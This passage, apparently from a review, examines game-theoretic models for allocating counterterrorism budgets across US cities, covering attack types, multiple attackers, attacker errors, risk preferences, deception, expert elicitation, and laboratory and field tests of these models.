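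The UASI grants began in 2003. The Center for Terrorism and Intelligence Studies collected the data on attacks up to March 2008, the Institute for the Study of Violent Groups collected them up to October 2011, and START's own staff then took over. START says the data for 1998 to 2007 were collected after the fact, when some media sources had already disappeared. A rise or fall in some type of attack during the first decade of UASI could therefore reflect the grants, a change in terrorists' behaviour or a change in how the data were collected. The US data are probably more consistent than the rest, because the Department of Homeland Security paid for a separate review of attacks in the United States from 1970 to 2018.

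START could find sources for only about 15 percent of the estimated attacks in 1993, so it keeps those cases in a separate file and leaves the year out of the main one. This is a particular problem for anyone studying bombings in New York, because the main file lacks the February 1993 truck bombing of the World Trade Center, which killed six people and injured more than a thousand.

The GTD counts a bombing as a success even if the bomb goes off in an empty street. Multiplying the success rate by the average loss in successful attacks still gives a sensible expected loss, because that average includes attacks that did little damage. Multiplying the same rate by the loss from a large bomb in a business district, such as an insurer might simulate, would greatly exaggerate the expected loss from an ordinary bombing.

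### What later work has done with attack types

Researchers have mostly extended the game in other directions. *A review of attacker-defender games* (Hunt and Zhuang, 2024) covers 127 journal articles from about 15 years and classifies their models by the order of moves, the number of players, the players' decisions and aims, and the time horizon. Its abstract does not list the attacker's choice of method as a separate feature, although Zhuang co-developed the 2019 model.

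Most of the 127 articles assume that the players are perfectly rational, risk-neutral and fully informed. Hunt and Zhuang found that when modellers drop these assumptions, they need new ones about how to represent uncertainty, and some models become too hard to solve. Attack types add to both difficulties. A defender who is unsure about one λ needs one probability distribution. With seven types, the defender needs seven distributions and also has to judge whether an error about one type makes an error about another more likely. More guards probably help against both armed assault and hostage taking, so a defender who overrates them would be wrong about both.

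*Reviewing Game Theory and Risk and Reliability in Infrastructures and Networks* (Hausken, Welburn and Zhuang, 2025) covers games with several targets, layered defences, power grids and transport networks. It discusses how attackers turn to other targets when one becomes harder to hit, but it has no section on how attackers choose a type of attack and does not mention the 2019 model. It concludes that combining game-theoretic models with evidence remains a challenge.

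Many other studies look at one method in detail. *A Review of Attacker–Defender Games and Cyber Security* (2024) describes a model of nuclear smuggling in shipping containers, in which partial inspection may be enough if the defender can credibly threaten severe retaliation. Otherwise, the defender probably has to inspect every container. Another model covers where to place patrol vessels to detect attackers in speedboats. Such models can represent how a particular defence works much better than a single λ can. But if a port adopts the best inspection policy, smugglers may switch to another route, and a model with one method leaves out that response.

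In *A Study on a Sequential One‐Defender‐N‐Attacker Game*, Xu and Zhuang (2019) study several attackers whose interests differ too much to treat them as one, and warn that merging them may lead the defender to invest badly. The same concern applies to attack types. In the model with one attacker, better protection against bombing leads the attacker to switch to another method. If the bombers and the kidnappers are different people who do not change their methods, the defender has to protect against each group separately and can suffer losses from both.

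## Six attackers, one for each type of attack

Zhang and Zhuang give one attacker a choice of seven methods. *Single-Leader-Multiple-Followers Stackelberg Security Game with Hypergame Framework* (Cheng, Chen and Hong, 2021) assigns each method to a separate attacker with its own budget. A bomber can move from New York to Chicago but can't switch to kidnapping. The defender still moves first, and each attacker then decides where to strike. The paper's counterterrorism example has six attackers, one for each attack type in the GTD except unarmed assault.

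### Payoffs that follow a straight line

In the notation used so far, with i for cities and k for attack types, attacker k's payoff is

sum over cities i of a_ik × [c_i g_ik + (C − c_i) u_ik]

where a_ik is what attacker k spends in city i, c_i is what the defender spends there and C is the defender's whole budget. The number u_ik is the attacker's gain in an unprotected city, per dollar of attack, and g_ik is the smaller gain in a protected one. If C is 1, the bracket is a weighted average of the two, so a city that gets 30 percent of the budget counts as 30 percent protected.

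The defender's payoff has the same shape:

sum over cities i of (a_i1 + … + a_i6) × [c_i G_i + (C − c_i) U_i]

G_i is the defender's payoff from an attack on a protected city, and U_i is its lower payoff from an attack on an unprotected one. Neither depends on who attacks, so an assassination in New York hurts the defender exactly as much as a bombing there of the same dollar amount. The six attackers differ in what they want but not in the damage they do, whereas in Zhang and Zhuang's model the consequences can differ by type of attack.

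Both formulas are linear in spending, so each dollar an attacker spends in a given city earns the same return. The attacker's best response is therefore to spend the whole budget in the city with the highest return. Suppose an attacker's return in New York is 0.6 without protection and 0.1 with full protection, and in Chicago 0.4 and 0.1. If the defender spends $620,000 of its $1 million on New York and the rest on Chicago, New York returns 0.290 and Chicago 0.286, and the attacker spends everything in New York. If the defender moves $10,000 from Chicago to New York, New York returns 0.285 and Chicago 0.289, and the attacker spends its whole $1 million in Chicago.

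In the linear game, the defender's spending has no diminishing returns. In this example, each $100,000 spent on New York lowers the attacker's return by 0.05, whether it is the first $100,000 or the tenth. With the exponential formula and λ at 0.05, the first million dollars cuts the chance of success by 4.9 percentage points and the twentieth million by 1.9, so the defender has a reason to spread money even if attackers never switch cities. In the linear game, the only reason to spread money is that attackers may switch. If the defender knew for certain where each attacker would strike, it would spend the whole budget on the city where protection was worth most.

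The linear form comes from games about guards. In *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014), a target either has a guard or does not, and the defender chooses the probability that it has one. If that probability is 30 percent, the attacker's expected payoff is a weighted average of the payoffs with and without a guard. Payoffs need not be linear in spending, because $300,000 may not buy 30 percent of the protection that $1 million would.

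The formula also fails when the defender's budget changes. In the example, doubling an evenly split budget from $1 million to $2 million raises the attacker's return in New York from 0.35 to 0.70, because the formula counts every dollar spent elsewhere as exposure. The model can be used to compare divisions of a fixed budget, but not to decide how large the budget should be.

### Attackers who misjudge their chances

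The simulation covers New York, Los Angeles, San Francisco, Washington and Chicago, and gives the defender and each of the six attackers $1 million. Cheng and colleagues chose illustrative payoffs from 0 to 0.7 rather than estimating them from attacks or losses. They set the success probability of every attack at 0.2, regardless of type or city, reasoning that the United States can stop some plots. Spending does not change this probability and affects the results only through the difference between the protected and unprotected payoffs.

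The attackers get the probability wrong. Attacker k believes that an attack on city i will succeed with probability

0.2 + d_ik × θ

where d_ik is a number between −1 and 1 and θ, the size of the error, runs from −0.2 to 0.2. At the extremes an attacker may think success impossible in one city and twice as likely as it really is in another. This is a fixed false belief, unlike the random slips of attackers who choose imperfectly.

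An error in the attacker's estimate of the chance of success matters only if it changes the ranking of the cities. An attacker who thinks every attack has a 10 percent chance of success, when the true chance is 20 percent, still picks the right city. Suppose the true chance is 20 percent in both of the top two cities, and a successful attack is worth 0.5 to the attacker in the best city and 0.3 in the next best. If the attacker underestimates the chance in the first and overestimates it in the second by the same amount, the two look equally good once the error reaches 5 percentage points, since 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.25 × 0.3.

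Cheng and colleagues prove a general version of this. For each attacker, they divide the gap between the returns in the best and second-best cities by the fastest rate at which an error could close it. Every attacker can make an error as large as the smallest of these results without losing anything. In the simulation this guaranteed error was 0.045, but the attackers' payoffs stayed the same up to 0.075. The guarantee is lower because it is based on the worst case for how quickly a rival city's payoff can change. In the example above it would be about 0.033, although the true threshold is 0.05. Other payoffs would give different numbers, so 0.045 and 0.075 illustrate the theorem and are not evidence about real terrorists.

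The guarantee also concerns the attackers' payoffs, whereas a government worries about its own losses. A defender who moves first tends to leave attackers nearly indifferent between cities, so a tiny error can lead them to attack a city that is only slightly worse for them. In the earlier two-city example where the two sides valued the cities in opposite ways, an attacker who slightly overestimated the chance of success in A would attack it and lose almost nothing, but the defender would lose four times as much as from an attack on B.

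### Mistakes, lies and whether anyone notices

Cheng and colleagues call it a misperception when the attackers are wrong about their own payoffs, perhaps because their information is poor, and the defender knows this but did not cause it. In a deception, the defender causes the false belief, choosing the lie that serves it best from those it is able to tell. For example, it might install dummy cameras to make a station look well guarded. In both cases the attackers don't know they are wrong, so each side is in effect playing a different game. Game theorists call this a hypergame.

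If the defender does something that makes no sense in the game as the attackers understand it, they may suspect that they have misunderstood and look for the truth. In a cognitively stable equilibrium, technically called a hyper Nash equilibrium, every player makes a best response in the game that player believes in, and the others behave as that player expects. Nothing then prompts the attackers to question their beliefs, so they can be badly wrong and never find out.

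In the clearest case, the defender can lure all six attackers to one city by convincing them that it is worth striking even under full protection. The defender then spends its whole budget there. This doesn't look suspicious, because the attackers expect the defender to guard the city they want. If that is also the city where the defender does best, it has no better lie to tell.

Under misperception, not every equilibrium with a single attacker is stable, contrary to what Cheng and colleagues conclude. Suppose there are two identical cities, where an attacker gains 1 if the city is unprotected and nothing if it is protected, and the defender gains the reverse. The defender's best plan is to split the budget evenly, which leaves the attacker indifferent between the cities and therefore willing to strike city A. But a defender who expected an attack on A would have spent the whole budget there,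 so the even split would surprise an attacker who has settled on A. The split makes sense only if the attacker is equally likely to choose either city.

A weaker result about the defender's plan still holds. According to *Security Games with Multiple Attacker Resources*, in many games with a single attack, the best plan for a defender who moves first is also a best plan when both sides move at once. With several simultaneous attacks, the two plans can differ, so a government facing six attackers has more reason to find out whether they can see how it has divided the money.

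Cheng and colleagues also ask how large a lie must be to help the defender. They show that small lies change nothing if one city is so attractive that every attacker would rather attack it fully protected than any other city unprotected. The 47-city game resembled this case only when λ was 0.001 and New York received the whole budget. When attackers are nearly indifferent between cities, a small lie could be very useful.

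Later papers develop the idea in other settings. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian hypergame approach to equilibrium stability and robustness in moving target defense*, study players who both lack information and hold false beliefs. Xin, Xu and Hong (2026), in *Deception Equilibrium Analysis for Three-Party Stackelberg Game with Insider*, add an insider to the defender and the outside attackers.

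### What goes wrong when several attackers become one

Xu and Zhuang study the effect of merging attackers by comparing a game with several attackers to the corresponding game with one. The defender moves first and everyone has full information. The numerical experiments use both the ratio and the exponential success functions.

The earlier two-city example with bombing and armed assault shows how treating separate attackers as one can lead to a bad split of the budget. Against one attacker who could use either method, the best split was 43.2 and 16.8. Now suppose a bomber and a gunman each attack once, and the defender wants to keep the total loss down.

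| Split (A, B) | Loss from one attacker who can use either method | Total loss from a separate bomber and gunman |
|---|---|---|
| 43.2 and 16.8 | 26.0 | 51.9 |
| 35.1 and 24.9 | 28.2 | 45.4 |

Against separate attackers, the defender does best with 35.1 and 24.9, the same split it would choose if it ignored armed assault. The other split leads to a 14 percent higher loss. Under that other split, the bomber strikes B and the gunman strikes A, and moving a million dollars from A to B would cut the loss from the bomb by about 1.3 and add only 0.26 to the loss from the gunman. A single attacker would respond to that move with an armed assault in A, which the bomber can't do.

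The best split also depends on how often each type attacks. The split of 35.1 and 24.9 remains best until gunmen attack about three times as often as bombers. When they attack five times as often, the best split is 43.2 and 16.8, so merging the two attackers does no harm. Merging also does no harm if the attackers are alike, because two identical bombers would choose the same city and double the loss.

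*Protecting Complex Infrastructures Against Strategic Attackers* (Hausken, 2007) allows every attacker to value every target differently. The copper and steel in the Statue of Liberty were worth about $575,000 at the prices Hausken used, but the statue's symbolic value is far higher and may vary greatly between groups. For a system that fails if any part fails, such as a pipeline, the defender finds the attacker most interested in each part and spends until that attacker's interest is the same across all parts. In the two-city example, this rule gives 43.2 and 16.8. When targets are independent, the losses add up, and the defender should minimise the sum. Cities are closer to independent targets, unless the government cares only about preventing the single worst attack.

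Hausken also notes that attackers rarely strike at the same time. The defender can solve the game for each attacker alone and for groups of them, then weight the answers by how likely each attacker or group is to attack. Cheng and colleagues instead have all six attack at once. Each can use only its own type of attack and must spend its whole budget, so none can choose not to attack.

Neither model fits the history of airport screening well. A game with six separate attackers rules out the groups that switched to kidnapping, and a game with one attacker and seven methods rules out the hijackers who gave up. Researchers could use the GTD to count how many groups use several methods and how often they change. Those counts would be a better basis for choosing between the models than mathematical convenience.

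Attackers may also affect one another, which the linear game excludes. In *Defending against multiple different attackers* (Hausken and Bier, 2011), several attackers compete for one asset. A very strong attacker may take so much of it that the others withdraw, and the defender then concentrates on the strong one. This model suits a fight over territory or money better than a bombing campaign, because one group's bomb in New York leaves the next group almost as much to attack.

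Cooperation between attackers also changes the defender's plan. In *Optimal defence-attack strategies between one defender and two attackers* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2020), the defender can spend on protecting its target or on striking the attackers. The paper uses invented payoffs and gives the three parties 15, 10 and 5 units of resources, varying who gets which amount. When the attackers care more about destroying the target than about surviving, the strongest defender puts 92 percent of its resources into protection if they cooperate and 80 percent if they act separately. The weakest defender puts in 9 percent if they cooperate and 75 percent if they act separately. Wu and colleagues conclude that a defender should strike more and protect less when the attackers act separately, but the weakest defender in their own results does the opposite.

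## Attackers who err, take risks or hide what they want

In the basic game, the attacker wants to maximise the defender's expected loss, sees all the defences and always picks the best target. Few terrorists fit that description, but the defender's best split also limits the expected loss from those who don't. In the 47-city game with λ at 0.01, that split leaves no city with an expected loss above $20.8 million. An attacker who misjudges the odds, likes risk or wants something other than damage may strike a different city, but a single attack still can't cost the defender more than that on average.

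This guarantee holds only if the defender's figures for the losses and λ are right. If they are, the only reason to plan for another kind of attacker is to get the loss below $20.8 million, and a defender who plans for one but misjudges the attacker could lose more than that.

### Attackers who ignore the defences

Shan and Zhuang work out this trade for an attacker who may not respond to the defences at all. With probability q the attacker is strategic and strikes wherever the expected loss is largest. Otherwise the attacker strikes city i with a fixed probability h_i. The defender minimises

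q × (largest v_i p(c_i)) + (1 − q) × (sum over cities of h_i v_i p(c_i))

They assume the government knows q and every h_i. In their main case, the non-strategic attacker picks at random among the N most valuable cities, where N is 1, 2, 5 or 47.

They then compare two false beliefs. A government may be certain that the attacker is strategic and use the game's split, or certain that the attacker is non-strategic and spend only where it expects an attack. The table shows both cases for λ = 0.01 and a non-strategic attacker who strikes New York or Chicago, along with the best split for a government that thinks the two kinds of attacker are equally likely.

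| Government's belief | New York | Chicago | San Francisco | Washington | Los Angeles | Loss if strategic | Loss if non-strategic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly strategic | 299 | 171 | 101 | 55 | 49 | 20.8 | 20.8 |
| Certainly non-strategic | 401 | 274 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 57.0 | 7.5 |
| Even odds | 323 | 195 | 84 | 38 | 33 | 24.5 | 16.4 |

(All amounts are in millions of dollars.)

The game's split loses 20.8 whether or not the attacker is strategic. Planning for a non-strategic attacker loses 7.5 if the attacker is non-strategic, but a strategic attacker would strike undefended San Francisco and cause a loss of 57. Planning for a non-strategic attacker is therefore better only if the chance of facing one is above (57 − 20.8) / (57 − 7.5), or 0.73. Shan and Zhuang calculate this threshold for four values of N and three of λ, and it runs from 0.73 to 1. When they vary the budget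 between zero and $2 billion, it stays above 0.58, though they acknowledge that it can drop below one half in extreme cases.

Three of the twelve thresholds are uninformative. When N is 47, the non-strategic attacker is equally likely to strike any city, and the best defence against that attacker is the same split as the game's solution. Both beliefs therefore lead to the same split, and the threshold is 1 by default.

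A government unsure about the attacker can choose a split between the two extremes. If strategic and non-strategic attackers are equally likely, the split in the last row has an expected loss of 20.5, only 2 percent lower than that of the game's split. If the chance of a non-strategic attacker is 0.73, the two extremes have the same expected loss, and the same formula gives a split with an expected loss of 16.4, a fifth lower. So the game's split is a good default, but a government with solid evidence that most attackers ignore defences can improve on it.

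### Attackers who make mistakes

Many attackers probably notice the defences but respond to them imperfectly. Quantal response is the usual way to model this. Better options are more likely, but the attacker sometimes picks a worse one, and small mistakes are more common than large ones. In the most common version, the logit, the probability of an attack on city i is

P_i = exp(κ U_i) / (sum over cities j of exp(κ U_j))

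where U_i is the attacker's expected gain in city i and κ is the attacker's precision. (Most papers write λ for this parameter, which here would clash with the cost-effectiveness of defence.) If κ is zero, every city is equally likely. As κ grows, the attacker approaches a best response. With two cities worth 40 and 30 to the attacker, a κ of 0.1 sends 73 percent of attacks to the better one, and a κ of 0.5 sends over 99 percent.

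Zhang, Wang and Zhuang (2021), in *Modeling Multi-target Defender-attacker Games with Quantal Response Attack Strategies*, study four games with an attacker who sometimes errs. They find that the defender's expected loss rises with the attacker's precision and approaches the loss against a perfect attacker. If the defender wrongly expects a perfect attacker, the loss is about the same as against one. The loss is highest when the attacker is perfect but the defender expects mistakes.

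The guarantee described earlier explains why overrating the attacker adds little to the defender's expected losses in these games. In the basic model, with the logit formula, the exponential success function and the same values for attacker and defender, planning for mistakes doesn't change the best allocation. A city with a larger expected loss attracts more attacks and loses more in each, so the defender always gains by moving money there from a defended city with a smaller loss, until the losses are equal. This holds whatever κ is. The differences that Zhang and colleagues report must therefore come from something the basic model lacks, such as attackers who value the cities differently.

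When the two sides value the cities differently, the attacker's mistakes can greatly increase the defender's loss. In the earlier example, the defender valued A at 100 and B at 50, and the attacker valued them the other way round. By making B slightly more attractive to the attacker, the defender ensured an attack on B and a loss of only 21.4. An attacker with a κ of 0.1 would hardly notice the difference and would strike each city half the time, for an average loss of 53.6. The best split against this attacker is about 8.9 for A and 11.1 for B, which reduces the average loss to 31.3. With that split, the loss would be 28.7 if the attacker made no mistakes.

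In this example, the defender loses 22.3 by wrongly expecting a perfect attacker and 7.3 by wrongly expecting mistakes. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite ranking, so a government can't assume that overrating the attacker is always the less harmful error. The example also undermines the convention that an indifferent attacker will choose what suits the defender, because a defender who relies on it is counting on a tiny difference in the attacker's payoffs to prevent a large loss.

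### What the real grants can say about attackers

Zhang and colleagues use UASI and GTD data to estimate the attacker's precision, κ. In this kind of estimate, the researcher treats the grants as the defences and the recorded attacks as the attackers' choices, then finds the κ that would make those choices most probable.

Suppose that New York had suffered three attacks for every one in Chicago. With RAND's property figures, the 2004 grants and λ at 0.01, the expected loss was $258 million in New York and $82 million in Chicago, so κ would be ln 3 / 176, or about 0.006 per million dollars. With λ at 0.16, the same grants leave a larger expected loss in Chicago than in New York, and no positive κ fits the attacks. The same attackers would then seem to prefer smaller losses, rather than seeming careless as they do with λ at 0.01, and nobody has measured λ for cities. A low κ may also describe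 attackers who make no mistakes but choose targets for reasons the model leaves out, such as living nearby.

Zhang and colleagues also find that the quantal model's split is closer to the real grants than the standard game's split. This is very weak evidence about terrorists, because the Department of Homeland Security chose the grants. The 2004 grants followed population, and FEMA's later formula leaves out how attackers respond to defences. A model can match the grants for reasons unrelated to attackers, as the standard game does when λ is 0.16.

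If the grants are evidence of anyone's mistakes, they are evidence of the defender's. *A Quantal Response Analysis of Defender-Attacker Sequential Security Games* (2024) models a defender who errs in choosing the split between two sites. The best split follows the rule from the two-city game when the defender makes no errors, but errors make the defender's choice probabilistic too.

### Attackers who like or dislike risk

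The standard attacker cares only about average damage, so a 10 percent chance of destroying something worth 100 is as good as the certainty of destroying something worth 10. A risk-averse attacker would prefer the certain 10, and a risk-seeking one would prefer the gamble.

A simple way to model an attacker's attitude to risk is to value a success in city i at v_i to the power s, where s is below 1 for a risk-averse attacker and above 1 for a risk-seeking one. In the two-city example, with values of 100 and 50 and λ at 0.05, the attacker is indifferent between the cities when A gets s × ln 2 / 0.05 more than B. If the budget is 20, A gets 16.9 when s is 1, but 13.5 when s is 0.5 and 19.7 when s is 1.4. This agrees with Zhang, Zhuang and Jose (2017), in *The Role of Risk Preferences in a Multi-Target Defender-Attacker Resource Allocation Game*, who find that the target the attacker values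 most should get more money as the attacker becomes more risk-seeking or less risk-averse.

They also find that a defender who wrongly treats the attacker as risk-neutral suffers much more damage, especially if the attacker is risk-seeking. In the two-city example, a defender who uses the plain split loses 42.9 against any attacker. A defender who knows that s is 0.5 can steer the attacker to B and lose 36.1, and one who knows that s is 1.4 can steer the attacker to A and lose 37.3. But these gains again depend on the attacker noticing very small differences. If the risk-averse attacker were equally likely to strike either city, the defender would lose 43.5 with the adjusted split, slightly more than with the plain one.

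Qian, Haskell and Tambe, in *Robust Strategy against Unknown Risk-averse Attackers in Security Games*, argue that terrorist groups are risk-averse. CREATE's *Modeling Attacker-Defender Games with Risk Preferences*, a project description from a homeland security research centre at the University of Southern California, cites Phillips's estimate of al-Qaeda's risk aversion. If terrorist groups are risk-averse, the defender should move some money away from the most valuable cities, but the gain is probably smaller than it would be against risk-seeking attackers.

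### Attackers whose aims the defender does not know

In Bier's model the attacker makes no mistakes, but the defender doesn't know how much each site is worth to the attacker. The attacker strikes site 1 instead of site 2 if a₁p₁ is larger than a₂p₂, where a is the site's value to the attacker and p is the chance that an attack there succeeds. The defender has only a probability distribution for the values, so it can only assign each site a probability of being attacked, which depends on the ratio of p₁ to p₂. Protecting site 1 makes an attack there less likely to succeed, but it also makes an attack on site 2 more likely.

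Extra protection at one site can therefore raise the defender's expected loss. Suppose a successful attack would cost the defender 50 at site 1 and 100 at site 2. Attacks on the two sites succeed with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and p₂ is 0.8 whatever the defender does. If the attacker's values for the two sites are independent draws from the same exponential distribution, the chance of an attack on site 1 is p₁ / (p₁ + p₂). Lowering p₁ from 1 to 0.59 cuts the expected loss from 63.3 to 58.6. Lowering it further, to 0.1, raises the loss to 71.7, because nearly nine attacks in ten now go to site 2. The defender should stop at 0.59 even if more protection were free. In the basic game, by contrast, extra protection at one site never raises the largest loss.

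Bier also finds that it is often right to leave a site undefended, even if an attack there would certainly succeed. This is more likely when the budget is small and the sites differ widely in value. If a country has thousands of equally valuable sites and no idea which the attacker prefers, each has a tiny chance of being the target but costs as much to protect as it would if there were only a few. A government that weighs the cost of defence against the losses it prevents should then defend none of them. A site that attackers are more likely to choose, such as a capital city's water system rather than a small town's, may still be worth protecting.

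These results assume that the attacker always attacks somewhere. Bier adds an opportunity cost K, which covers the resources an attack uses, the likely retaliation and anything else the attacker gives up by attacking. The attacker now strikes only if a site's expected value exceeds K, so protection deters some attacks and shifts others to different sites. When K is low, a rise in K makes defence more worthwhile, because defence is then more likely to make the attacker give up. When K is already high, attacks are rare and a further rise makes defence less worthwhile. Bier suggests that September 11 revealed a lower K than Americans had assumed, which would explain why defence spending rose. When there are too many targets to protect, raising K through intelligence work, threats of retaliation or aid may do more good than guarding sites.

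A government with limited intelligence resources has to decide what to find out about an attacker. Nikoofal and Gümüs, in *On the Value of Terrorist's Private Information*, compare learning whether the attacker responds to defences with learning which target a non-strategic attacker prefers. The attacker in their model also chooses how much effort e to make, and the expected share of the target that the attack destroys is

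P = 1 − exp(−β e / c)

where c is the spending on defence and β the effectiveness of the attack. A strategic attacker who gains v per target destroyed and pays for the effort will choose e = (c / β) × ln(β v / c). Putting this back into the formula gives an expected loss of v − c / β. Every dollar of defence removes the same amount from the loss until c reaches β v, when the attacker gives up.

The non-strategic attacker always attacks a fixed favourite target, but adjusts the effort to the defences. Each dollar spent on a target has a constant effect, proportional to the target's value times the chance that it is the favourite. The defender should therefore concentrate the money on the few targets where that product is largest, whereas against a strategic attacker the defender should spread the money to equalise the losses. Because the two plans differ so much, Nikoofal and Gümüs find that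 knowing whether the attacker is strategic is worth more than knowing the favourite target. Both kinds of information lose their value once the budget is large enough.

That advice depends on the formula for an attack's chance of success. With the exponential function that Shan and Zhuang use, defense spending has diminishing returns, so the plans for the two kinds of attacker differ less and mistaking one kind for the other does less harm.

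Nikoofal and Gümüs also suggest that the September 11 attackers may have ignored defences, since New York and Boston were among the largest recipients of homeland security grants between 2000 and 2008. But most of those grants came after the attacks, and New York received its grants largely because of them, so they don't show what defences the hijackers saw in 2001. The 9/11 Commission also concluded that terrorists study defences.

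### Asking experts what terrorists want

A defender can also narrow the uncertainty by consulting experts. Wang (2013), in *Methods Development for Optimal Defense against Adaptive Adversaries*, a dissertation that Bier supervised, describes a target's value to the attacker as a sum of attributes such as deaths, property loss and symbolic importance, each with an unknown weight. Experts often find it hard to state weights directly, so Wang asks them only to rank the targets.

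An expert's ranking of cities can reveal how much weight the expert thinks terrorists give each attribute of a target. Suppose the attributes are deaths and property loss, each measured as a fraction of RAND's figure for New York. Washington has 29 expected deaths and a property loss of $36 million, and San Francisco has 24 and $57 million. An expert who thinks terrorists prefer Washington is implying that deaths carry more than about 76 percent of the weight. If three-quarters of the experts rank Washington higher, the defender can use a technique called probabilistic inversion to look for a probability distribution that gives a 75 percent chance to weights in that range.

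Some expert rankings don't match any choice of weights on the two measures. Los Angeles has lower figures than Washington on both, so an expert who ranks Los Angeles higher must be considering something else. Wang adds an unobserved attribute to represent whatever matters to the attacker but hasn't occurred to the defender. *Target-Hardening Decisions Based on Uncertain Multiattribute Terrorist Utility* also allows for attributes unknown to the defender, in a game about protecting infrastructure. Wang and Bier (2012), in *Optimal Defensive Allocations in the Face of Uncertain Terrorist Preferences*, use experts' rankings to divide a budget among ten US urban areas.

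*Expert Elicitation of Adversary Preferences Using Ordinal Judgments* (2013) presents it as an advantage that its method preserves disagreement among experts instead of pushing them towards a consensus. But the experts could all be wrong. Bier led CREATE's project *Calibration of Expert Judgments in Counterterrorism Risk Assessment*, which gave more weight to experts who had done better on a set of test questions. That helps only if those experts are also better at guessing a terrorist group's aims, which researchers can rarely check.

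Wang finds that a defender who is very unsure what the attacker is capable of generally does not need to know exactly what the attacker wants. Hausken (2014), in *Choosing what to protect when attacker resources and asset valuations are uncertain*, likewise extends Bier's model to an attacker whose resources the defender does not know.

### When to hide the defences

Bier's finding that a public allocation beats a secret one applies when the defender has allocated the money well. A government that has guarded minor sites and neglected major ones may prefer to keep its allocation secret, since publishing it would send attackers to the major ones.

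Bier lists other reasons for secrecy. Some defences, like air marshals, come in whole units. A government that can't put a marshal on every flight protects more flights by hiding which ones have them. Some attackers don't know which targets are valuable and could find out by looking at what the defender guards. Computer security teams exploit this with honeypots, decoy machines that appear to hold valuable data. Other attackers take pride in beating strong defences. Bier's examples are hackers who break into Defense Department computers and terrorists who might win more publicity by striking the Pentagon than an easy target.

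Spending can also reveal which sites are weak, as in Powell's model. If weak sites are no easier to improve than strong ones, the defender should generally spend as though it didn't know which sites were weak. If an extra dollar does more good at a weak site, the protection may be worth the risk of revealing the weakness. A government could combine this with Bier's advice by publishing how much each city gets but keeping secret how the city divides the money among its buildings.

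### Laboratory tests

Researchers don't know real terrorists' payoffs, so they can't easily tell whether a surprising attack was a mistake or served an unusual aim. In a laboratory, they set the payoffs themselves. Holt and Palfrey (2022), in *Bilateral Conflict*, put 96 University of Virginia students in pairs of one attacker and one defender. Each pair played 20 rounds with one set of payoffs and 20 with another. The attacker chose between two methods and the defender between two defences, each of which worked better against one of the methods. The instructions used neutral labels such as "Left" and "Right". The students earned about $30 each.

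Method 1 paid the attacker A if the defender had guarded against it and B if not. Method 2 paid 4 and 7 in the same circumstances, in units of ten cents. The defender lost what the attacker gained. If both players are perfectly rational, the attacker uses method 1 with probability

3 / (3 + B − A)

where 3 is the difference between method 2's two payoffs. Only the gap between A and B matters, so raising both by the same amount should leave the attacker's choices unchanged. In theory the defender guards more often against method 1, just enough to cancel its advantage. Doubling both should make the attacker use method 1 less, even though it has become better.

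| Payoffs of method 1 (A, B) | Perfect rationality | Quantal response | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 8 | 33% | 36% | 33% |
| 3 and 6 | 50% | 41% | 49% |
| 6 and 12 | 33% | 59% | 59% and 63% |

(The figures show how often attackers used method 1. Two groups played with payoffs of 6 and 12.)

When method 1 improved, attackers used it much more, contrary to the rational prediction in both groups, partly because defenders adjusted too little. As method 1's payoffs rose from 2 and 8 to 6 and 12, defenders should have gone from guarding against it in 44 percent of rounds to 89 percent, but they went from 59 to 81 percent. At 81 percent, method 1 still had an average payoff of about 7.1, compared with 6.4 for method 2. A perfect attacker who knew this would have used method 1 every time, but the attackers used it about six times in ten.

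The quantal figures use a precision of 0.70, which Holt and Palfrey fitted to the same data, so some agreement is expected. But the same value had to fit the choices of both attackers and defenders under all three sets of payoffs. Holt and Palfrey also prove that, for the equal increase, quantal response predicts more use of method 1 at any level of precision. For payoffs of 3 and 6, the rational prediction was almost exact and closer than the quantal one.

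In a further test, Holt and Palfrey treated method 2's payoffs as unknown and estimated them from the students' choices. The quantal model gave estimates of 7.1 and 3.7, close to the true 7 and 4. The rational model gave 7.6 and 3.1, and a statistical test decisively rejected it. Anyone who infers terrorists' aims from their attacks using a model that assumes no mistakes will therefore misinterpret mistakes as preferences.

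The two players in this experiment chose at the same time, so the attacker never saw the defence. Holt and Palfrey describe another experiment, by Yang and colleagues in 2013, in which 40 paid online participants played only the attacker. The defender had three patrols to place among eight entrances to Los Angeles International Airport, and the participants chose where to attack. A patrol plan based on quantal response, with a precision of 0.76 taken from earlier work, was the most effective in most cases. The closeness of 0.76 to 0.70 means little by itself, because precision depends on the units of the payoffs. Yang (2017), in a thesis on attackers' decisions, also considers prospect theory, in which people misjudge probabilities and feel losses more strongly than gains.

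The two experiments show that people can depart from the rational prediction even when they know every payoff, but they don't show how terrorists behave. A student playing for small sums has less reason to think hard than a group that has planned for months, but the group also faces stress and poor information, and cannot practise 20 times.

### Tests against recorded attacks

Field data can show whether attackers outside the laboratory respond as the models predict. Holt and Palfrey discuss a 2022 study by Graeme Blair, Darin Christensen and Michael Gibilisco of rebel attacks on oil facilities in Africa. In the simplest version of their model, the targets are a refinery and a stretch of pipeline, and both sides value the refinery θ times as much as the pipeline. Rebels gain nothing from attacking a guarded site. The government guards the refinery with probability θ / (1 + θ), and the rebels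 attack it with probability 1 / (1 + θ). If the refinery is worth three times as much as the pipeline, the government guards it 75 percent of the time and the rebels attack it 25 percent of the time.

Blair and colleagues studied the locations of insurgent attacks in several African countries and found that rebels did concentrate on the less critical pipelines and varied where they struck. A defender who judged the danger only by each target's value would have expected them to attack the refinery.

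The finding supports the idea that attackers respond to defences, but it is a weak test of how precisely they respond. Pipelines are long and hard to guard, so even a careless attacker would find them easier to attack. Holt and Palfrey point out that the study's method can't show whether perfect or error-prone attackers fit the data better, because that would require estimates of what each site was worth to each group.

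Changes in the oil price offer a sharper test between perfect rationality and the quantal model. In the model, a higher price raises θ, and perfectly rational rebels then attack refineries less often because the government guards them more. In the laboratory, attackers used method 1 more after its payoffs doubled, although perfectly rational ones would have used it less. If the share of attacks on refineries rises with the oil price, that would favour the quantal model.

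## Spending that protects every city at once

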